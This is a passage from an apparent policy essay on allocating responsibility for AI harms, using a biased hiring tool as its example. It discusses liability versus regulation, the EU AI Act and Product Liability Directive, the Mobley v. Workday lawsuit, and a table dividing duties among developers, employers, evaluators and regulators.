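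Liability would protect people who are not customers. A developer that must pay for any damage its product does will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, and no official has to know in advance what that is. This helps when developers replace their models every few months. Detailed rules can also burden small companies more than their large competitors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the recent amendments postponed this problem instead of solving it.

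The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and that it is cheap to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not afford to pay for all the harm or would probably never be sued. AI developers usually know more about the risks than officials do, which favours liability. But a hidden harm from AI can be spread among many people, appear late and be hard to trace, and each of these makes a lawsuit less likely.

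The hiring tool shows how large this gap is. Group B loses 30,000 interviews per million applicants because of it. If each interview is worth $500, the loss is $15 million, and a developer liable for all of it would willingly spend $2 million to fix the tool. But few people would hire a lawyer to recover $500. Even if one victim in a thousand won a claim, the developer would pay only $15,000.

Almost no rejected applicant could prove her case alone. The tool rejects 910,000 of the million applicants from group B, and a fair tool would have advanced 30,000 of those. The chance that the bias denied any one of them an interview is therefore about 3%, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. The applicants have a strong case as a group, so whether liability works here depends on whether the law lets them sue together and prove the harm with statistics.

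Competition doesn't fill the gap. An employer that gets a good shortlist from a hiring tool has no reason to complain about it, and Knowles and Richards add that public distrust will not "express itself in market forces" when people cannot refuse the product. The argument for relying on the market is most convincing for harms that buyers or victims can see, and weakest for societal harm, where the loss may not fall on any particular person.

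### When advice to users shifts the blame

Telling people to be careful with AI is sensible, but it can suit companies that would rather not change their products. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that companies opposed to regulation have often encouraged people to see systemic problems as matters of individual behaviour. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

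There is some evidence that individual solutions weaken support for stronger ones. In experiments by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein (2019), people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a scheme that nudged households towards green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. These experiments were about climate policy, so they are only indirect evidence about AI, but they suggest that anyone who teaches people to use AI carefully should also tell them which harms careful use will not prevent.

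Blame can also fall on a worker who has little real control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A Workday spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". But suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter has time to read only the top 50. She decides which of those 50 applicants get interviews, but never sees the other 950, who would be the most affected by any bias in the ranking.

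Under this critique, users of AI are still responsible for what they can see and control. An employer that buys a hiring tool without asking how it was tested is responsible for that choice, and so is a person who sends a friend an accusation that a chatbot wrote. The employer can see and control much more than a job applicant can, so it is more responsible.

### How the law divides duties in late 2026

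#### Developers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, to its "provider", which is usually the developer. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine its data for bias, document and test the system, write instructions for deployers, and monitor the system after selling it.

An employer that deploys the tool must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor its performance, and report serious problems. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool, which would let them know what to ask about. Applicants who are significantly affected by the resulting decision can request an explanation of the AI system's role, but an explanation of one rejection cannot show whether rejection rates differ between groups.

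The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short to measure a bias. An employer with 500 applicants from each group in a year would have about 250 from each in six months, and its chance of detecting the gap in the example would fall from about one in three to one in five.

The Act also addresses an accountability gap that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, and a company that builds on the model may not have full access to it. Under the Act, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. The original developer must then give the employer information, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. These rules make clear who is responsible, but the employer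 may still be unable to examine how the developer trained the model.

Most of these duties do not yet apply to hiring tools, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. The same amendments could make bias easier to measure because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect it. Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to them, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health.

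Of the laws described here, the AI Act does the most to address harms with no individual victim. A regulator can penalise a developer for failing to check for bias without having to identify an applicant who was denied a job as a result. However, the high-risk rules apply only to listed uses and protect only listed interests, so they do not cover a loss of variety in people's writing. The Act's separate rules on systemic risk are broader but cover only the most capable general-purpose models.

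#### AI literacy

Since February 2025 the AI Act has also dealt with AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate AI for them, had enough AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy training. The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's entry on the law, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*, covers the literacy duty.

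Both the original duty and the Commission's proposal concern people who operate AI for an organisation. Someone who uses a chatbot privately is not a "deployer" and has no duties under the Act. People who operate AI for an organisation are the right people to train. A trained recruiter might ask the developer for selection rates by group, or notice that a tool never recommends anyone with a career break. Training an applicant would not give her those figures or let her see the other candidates.

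#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

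The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows this is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules could help someone whose mental health a chatbot has damaged, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury, damaged property and lost data. They would not help a rejected job applicant, because under the directive's preamble discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. Societal harms that injure no individual are even further from what the directive covers.

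In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which it said would make it easier to bring claims such as those over discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. European job applicants can still sue under equality laws, but without the help the directive would have given them.

#### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts are deciding whether a developer can be liable for discrimination in other companies' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. One rejection arrived after 55 minutes, according to HR Reporter's *What the Workday lawsuit means for Canadian HR leaders*. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools look at qualifications, not race, age or disability.

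Employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday says it made none of the decisions. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it acted as the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This is one legal answer to the problem of many hands, because a company that takes over part of a decision can share the liability for it.

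The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on the theory that its tools have unequal effects, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In March 2026 she also ruled that job applicants may bring such claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

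Workday's arguments show how much the applicants depend on other people's records. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. These are Workday's claims, not court findings. But if employers and developers don't record age, or don't record which applications a tool scored, applicants may be unable to prove bias even if it exists.

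Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. This is only weak evidence that the features are harmless, because rejection and silence are normal with or without AI. The applicants' lawyers cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare interview rates for each group of applicants at the two sets of employers, allowing for other differences between the employers.

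The case also shows that private lawsuits can continue when a regulator withdraws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop enforcing the law on unequal effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mobley's lawsuit continued because he did not need the agency's permission.

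A victory would directly address collective harm, meaning the losses of the applicants who sued. It could address societal harm only indirectly, if the court ordered changes to the tool and those changes made hiring fairer for everyone. The case exists only because some applicants suspected a problem.

### Dividing the work on a hiring tool

The table assigns responsibility for each task and for the remedy, for a hiring tool like the one in the example. It follows from the principles above and is not a summary of any existing law.

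| Task | Actor best placed | What that actor needs from others | How it fails if someone defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a possible harm | Developer, which can compare results across many employers | Employers' records of who applied and who advanced; reports from applicants and recruiters | If employers keep no record of age, sex or ethnicity, a gap stays invisible. If the developer doesn't look, only chance or a determined applicant will expose it |
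| Measuring it | Specialist evaluator that a regulator appoints | Pooled records from employers; the regulator's power to demand them; money from the companies that profit | Without pooling, each audit is too small and biased tools pass. If the developer picks the evaluator, it can pick a lenient one |
| Finding the cause | Developer and evaluator together | Training data, past versions and each employer's settings | If the developer withholds these, the evaluator can show a gap but only guess at its cause, and developer and employers can blame each other |
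| Judging whether it is acceptable | Legislature for the general rule; court or regulator for the particular tool | Error rates from evaluators; evidence from applicants about what rejection costs them | If lawmakers set no standard, whoever chose the evaluator's threshold has in effect made the rule |
| Remedy | Developer, which can correct the tool for every employer at once | A clear finding; a regulator or court that can order the change; employers willing to stop using the tool | If the developer refuses and the regulator does nothing, applicants have to rely on group lawsuits, which can take years |

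Others can partly make up for several of these failures. An employer can check its own results when the developer doesn't, and applicants can sue when a regulator withdraws. But if employers and the developer fail to keep records, nobody can reconstruct them later, so the duty to keep them deserves the strictest enforcement.

Applicants appear in the table only as sources of information. An applicant can report that a rejection came within an hour, or that a form would not accept her dates of employment, and leave it to someone with more data to find out whether this happened to others. Reporting should be easy but not a legal duty. Companies should not be able to treat an applicant's silence as evidence that their tool is fair.

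People who use AI themselves can do somewhat more. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel can describe it again from the other person's side, ask a friend who knows both people, and wait a day before sending a message the chatbot wrote. These precautions protect her and the people she deals with directly. A recruiter who uses AI to rank applications has a greater responsibility because her use of it affects strangers. She can read a random sample of the applications the tool ranked low, and tell her employer and the developer if she keeps finding good candidates among them.
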